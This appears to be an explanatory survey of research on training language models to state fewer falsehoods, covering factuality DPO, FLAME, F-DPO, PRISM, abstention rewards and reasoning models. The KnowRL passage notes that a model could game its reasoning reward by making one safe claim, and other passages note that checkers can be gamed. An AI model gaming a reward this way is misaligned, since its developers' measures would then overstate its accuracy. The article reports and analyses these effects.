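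Exam formats can hide errors, though they don't cause them. Magesh and colleagues gave legal tools practice questions from a bar exam course and graded the whole answer instead of a multiple-choice letter, and the tools still hallucinated often. In the Thai results, checking only the verdict would have hidden poor reasoning. When 13 open-weight models had the relevant sections and the law had not changed, 61% of their answers agreed with the court. Those answers scored only about 5 out of 10 on average, because the reasoning was often poor. Better models and search can raise both scores, but the gap between them is visible only if the test grades the reasoning.

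## What happens when training rewards factual accuracy directly?

Training that rewards factual accuracy makes models state fewer falsehoods, often far fewer on questions like those used in training. Part of the improvement comes from writing less or declining to answer, and the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory often changes little. The gains can shrink or disappear on other kinds of prompts. Reasoning training, which mostly rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming, has raised factual accuracy in some models and lowered it in others. Findings on reasoning training differ partly because studies measure different things.

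### Choosing the answer with more true claims

The basic idea is to split an answer into separate claims, check each one, and train the model to produce answers with a larger share of true claims. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did this without any human labels. Llama 1 7B, an early Meta base model, wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and GPT-3.5 split them into claims. A smaller model then checked each claim against Wikipedia. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer. This gave up to 45 pairs per person and up to 13,320 in total.

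The researchers trained on these pairs with DPO, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-E\left[\log\sigma(\beta m)\right],\qquad m=s(y_w)-s(y_l),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. The quantity $s(y)$ is positive if training has made answer $y$ more probable and negative if it has made it less so. The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. It starts at zero, and the loss falls as $m$ grows.

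Their second method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times. If 14 of the answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.7. This score depends only on the most common answer, so a claim that Ma plays the flute would also get 0.7. The method favours subjects on which the model answers consistently, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

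The table shows the average number of claims per answer from Llama 2 7B, for biographies and for questions about medical conditions:

| Training | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Share right | Medical, right | Medical, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version, with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
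| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training with Wikipedia checks reduced errors and raised the number of correct claims above the level after supervised finetuning, so the model wasn't simply writing less. Training on confidence slightly reduced the number of correct claims. On medical questions, the confidence method raised the older Llama 1's share of correct claims only slightly, from 63.0% to 64.2%.

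The same kind of automatic checker produced both the training pairs and these scores, so the model could have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues had people check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. By their count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies, about the same gain as the checker measured. On medical questions it rose from 66% to 84%, a gain of 18 points where the checker had measured 27. Most of the improvement was therefore real, though the checker seems to have overestimated it in medicine.

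The gains were smaller when the researchers applied the Wikipedia method to Meta's chat version. The share of correct claims rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions. They also trained and tested each model on only one kind of task, whereas an assistant has to write stories and plan parties too.

### FLAME

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a general assistant more accurate. They began with a small experiment in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. Given a few examples, the base model got 39.1% of its claims right, or 55.4% when it could also use retrieved documents. After finetuning on the more accurate biographies, written with retrieval, the model got 35.7% of its claims right, slightly less than the 37.9% it got after finetuning on those written without retrieval.

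Preference training made the problem much worse when the preferred answers were biographies written with retrieval and the rejected ones were written without it. Accuracy fell to 23.5%. It rose to 41.6% when the model's own more accurate biographies were preferred over its less accurate ones. The likely reason for the drop is that the retrieved documents contained facts the model hadn't learned, and training on such facts can teach a model to guess.

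FLAME applies this lesson to both stages of post-training. The researchers started with 3,200 prompts and human answers from Open Assistant, and had a model sort the prompts by whether they called for facts. The model classed "Please give me a brief history of coffee" as factual, but not a request for a story about a pig who goes to the Moon. The researchers replaced the human answers to factual prompts with ones the base model had written after seeing five similar examples, and kept the human answers for the rest.

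In the preference stage, the finetuned model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them for how well they followed the instruction. For factual prompts, a separate reward model split the answers into claims, looked for evidence and calculated the share of claims that were correct. The most and least accurate answers formed an extra training pair, unless their scores for following instructions differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale. This limit kept training from favouring an accurate answer that ignored the request.

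These are the results for biographies by Llama 2 70B:

| Training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Ordinary supervised finetuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Ordinary finetuning, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME finetuning | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
| FLAME finetuning, then FLAME DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |
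| Meta's chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

Ordinary finetuning roughly doubled the number of false claims, and ordinary DPO added more. DPO also increased false claims on two sets of more varied factual prompts. Answers grew longer as well, though, and on one of those sets the share of correct claims rose slightly, from 38.6% to 41.6%. Whether DPO made the model less factual on that set depends on whether errors are measured by number or by share.

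FLAME recovered about half of the accuracy lost in ordinary training without making the model worse at following instructions. On 805 general prompts, a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to the ordinary model's 51.2% of the time, compared with 40.8% for a version whose preference training used only the factual pairs. FLAME still made twice as many false claims per biography as the base model.

Keeping the two scores separate may have been unnecessary. In a variant that started from ordinary finetuning, adding the scores gave almost the same accuracy and a win rate of 50.1%, against 51.7% for separate pairs. Sorting the prompts mattered more. When the researchers applied factual training to every prompt, accuracy rose by about 2 points but the win rate fell to 46.8%.

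FLAME's examples also suggest that it avoids some errors by writing less about little-known people. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many mistakes, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. For the much better-known actor Ji Sung, both wrote detailed and mostly correct answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues found no significant differences between their models on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

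### F-DPO and mislabelled preferences

Existing preference datasets contain some pairs in which the preferred answer is wrong. Suppose a rater prefers a fluent reply that Australia's capital is Sydney to the bare answer "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes F-DPO, which corrects such pairs. Each answer is labeled as either factual or containing a hallucination. If only the preferred answer contains a hallucination, F-DPO swaps the two, so "Canberra" becomes the preferred answer.

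The method then changes the loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{F\text{-}DPO}}=-E\left[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\bigr)\right],\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer contains a hallucination and 0 if the two labels match. When $\Delta h$ is 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. When it is 1, the model has to reach a margin of $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 100, before the loss falls to the level where ordinary DPO starts.

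The push towards the preferred answer is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in ordinary DPO and to $\sigma(-\beta(m-\lambda))$ for these pairs in F-DPO. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the extra term only nearly doubles the push at the start, from 0.5 to almost 1. But when $m$ reaches 50, the push is 0.007 in ordinary DPO and still 0.99 in F-DPO. The extra term therefore works mainly by making training continue long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

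The researchers trained seven open, instruction-tuned models on 45,000 pairs of answers. Some of the rejected answers were made by having a language model insert errors into correct ones. The hallucination rate was the share of answers that scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. F-DPO cut this rate from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B, while ordinary DPO cut it only to 30.2%. Swapping labels alone reduced it to 28.0% and adding the margin alone to 15.0%, so the margin accounted for most of the reduction. Across the seven models, F-DPO lowered the rate in all but Gemma 2 2B, where it rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five.

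GPT-4o-mini judged factuality in both training and testing. Its scores correlated well (0.8) with human ratings on a sample of outputs, but some of its decisions had little to do with facts. For example, when a prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied and 9 to one that refused. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini was also told to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinations when labelling the training data.

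The gain for Qwen3-8B did not carry over to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. Its hallucination rate there rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24, and its helpfulness score fell slightly. On these prompts, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate in four of the seven models and raised it in three, mostly by tiny amounts. Qwen3-8B seems to have had an unusual problem with the original test prompts, because GPT-4o-mini judged 49% of its answers to them inadequate before training, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. The fivefold reduction is therefore a poor guide to how F-DPO would affect answers to ordinary questions.

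### PRISM and overconfident imitation

PRISM changes supervised finetuning, so it needs no preference pairs. Xu and colleagues first marked the parts of each training answer that state facts and gave every sentence a risk score. A sentence also inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it depends on. If a biography gives the wrong year for a marriage, a later sentence that uses it to give the year of the couple's tenth anniversary is risky too.

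Ordinary finetuning keeps raising the probability $p$ of each token in the example answer. At risky tokens, PRISM adds a penalty for being too sure. If the penalty has weight $k$ relative to the usual loss, the total at that token is

$$-\log p-k\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p=1/(1+k)$, or about 87% when $k=0.15$. Ordinary finetuning would push the token's probability towards 100%. PRISM applies the penalty only where the example's token is already the model's most probable one and would remain so after the adjustment.

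PRISM's gains were small. An average of three factual scores rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-4B, two other penalty strengths gave lower averages than ordinary finetuning, so the half-point gain could easily be noise. General abilities did not fall on average. The factual tests supplied the model with text, including five retrieved passages for each trivia question, so they can show that PRISM helps a model use a source but not that it makes answers from memory more accurate.

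### When a reward favours abstaining

None of these methods explicitly rewards a model for saying "I don't know". Reinforcement learning can, by giving separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If these are $R$, $W$ and $A$, and the model's best answer has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

$$qR+(1-q)W>A,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

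Three 2025 papers use quite different values: *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues), *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues), and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues).

| Reward scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not right | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
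| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |

All three use versions of an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer, and in four attempts it gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the first scheme all four get −1, so the comparison provides no training signal. Under TruthRL's scheme the average is −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and the wrong answers score below it. If the group instead has three abstentions and one right answer, the average is 0.25 and the abstentions become less likely.

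Wei, Yang and colleagues compared the two schemes on four sets of questions. Each cell gives the average percentages of questions that a model answered rightly and wrongly:

| Model and setting | Before training | Right-or-not reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
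| Qwen 2.5 7B, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

Models trained with the right-or-not reward almost never abstained. They gave the most right answers, but when answering from memory they also gave more wrong ones. TruthRL avoided most of the wrong answers but also gave fewer right ones. For Llama answering from memory, it gave 42.8 fewer wrong answers and 5.7 fewer right ones per 100 questions, which is better overall if a wrong answer does more than about 0.13 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Only Llama with retrieval became clearly more accurate than before training.

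Some loss of right answers is hard to avoid, but supervised finetuning lost far more than TruthRL did. After being trained to imitate "I don't know" on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts, Qwen answered only 9.8% of questions correctly from memory and 11.3% wrongly. TruthRL got almost twice as many right with a similar number of errors.

KnowRL also rewards the reasoning that comes before an answer. GPT-4o-mini splits that reasoning into claims and checks them against a knowledge base, and the reward increases by up to one point depending on the share of claims it can support. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 57.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions wrongly, down from 78.0%. Wrong answers fell because the model refused more often, with refusals rising from 20.3% to 40.7%. It got about five questions right both before and after.

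Checking the reasoning may not have helped much. In the same experiment, TruthRL's simpler reward reduced wrong answers to 61.0% for the DeepSeek model. For the other model tested, the rate of wrong answers was 56.0% with TruthRL and 60.3% with KnowRL. A model can also game KnowRL's extra reward, since reasoning with one safe claim gets the same reward as reasoning with twenty supported ones. The training did carry over somewhat to another language, as wrong answers to Chinese questions fell by 10 points even though the knowledge base was mainly in English.

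### Do reasoning models make more factual errors?

The DeepSeek model in that experiment is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers usually train such models on problems whose answers a program can check, and it is unclear how this should affect factual accuracy. More reasoning might help a model recall something or notice a mistake, but it cannot supply an obscure birthday that the model never learned.

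DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. To explain the conflict, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with versions that don't reason. They sorted them by whether their reasoning training had used supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning or both. These are some of their results, in percentages of questions answered correctly:

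| Reasoning training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Supervised finetuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
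| Supervised finetuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests, while every model trained with only one stage got worse on at least one test. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages reduces hallucination and using only one increases it.

The baseline for this comparison varies. Most of the models with both stages were compared with a version that had already been through ordinary post-training, and the rest with base models. For Qwen3-32B, the two scores come from the same model with reasoning switched off and on, so the difference between them is not an effect of training. The study used models that others had released, and those models also differ in size and training data.

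These scores also measure only accuracy, which can fall without a model stating more falsehoods. Some scores were low because models never finished answering. The researchers found repetitive reasoning in 18% of the SimpleQA failures of one model trained only with reinforcement learning, compared with 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. One model repeated an invented quotation from *House of the Dragon* until it ran out of space. Another concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz group, but named someone else in its answer.

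Yao and colleagues also report that the internal activity of models with only one stage no longer contained information about the models' uncertainty. That evidence is doubtful because nine of the ten accuracy figures they give for their uncertainty probes are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mix-up in the table.

Different measures could explain much of the conflict between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's results, because a model that attempts more questions can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Reasoning models don't have to guess, either. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are both reasoning models with similar accuracy on SimpleQA, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

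### Short answers and refusals that depend on the prompt

Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models on short questions and long answers. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4% and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. On the harder SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. This fits the 10% threshold in their reward, which makes guessing worthwhile on many TriviaQA questions but few SimpleQA ones. Another model's errors fell quickly in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose only later, so abstaining was apparently easier to learn than answering correctly.

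For long answers, the model earned one point if every claim was supported and nothing otherwise. This scoring strongly favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims earns the point 36% of the time and one with five claims earns it 77% of the time. The researchers subtracted up to 0.2 points for a lack of detail, but even with the full penalty, the short answer would average 0.57 points, compared with 0.36 for the long one.

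Qwen3-4B's answers did get shorter. The last two columns follow from the others:

| Test | Claims per answer | Share right | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Open questions on many subjects | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

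On biographies, the trained model made fewer errors without losing correct claims, although it also refused about 30% of the requests. On the open questions, it dropped three correct claims for every wrong one, so a user who wants a thorough explanation might prefer the original model for those questions. The results for supplied texts may be somewhat inflated, because the model that checked the claims had also provided the training reward. A different model, with access to search, checked the claims in the other two tests.

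The researchers tried to restore the missing detail. When they rewarded the model for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, the number of claims barely increased. Rewarding the number of claims directly did increase it, but made the model less accurate than the other versions on all three tests.

Abstention also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, the researchers included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they tested the model without the instruction, it recognised none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a chatbot receives before the user's first message.
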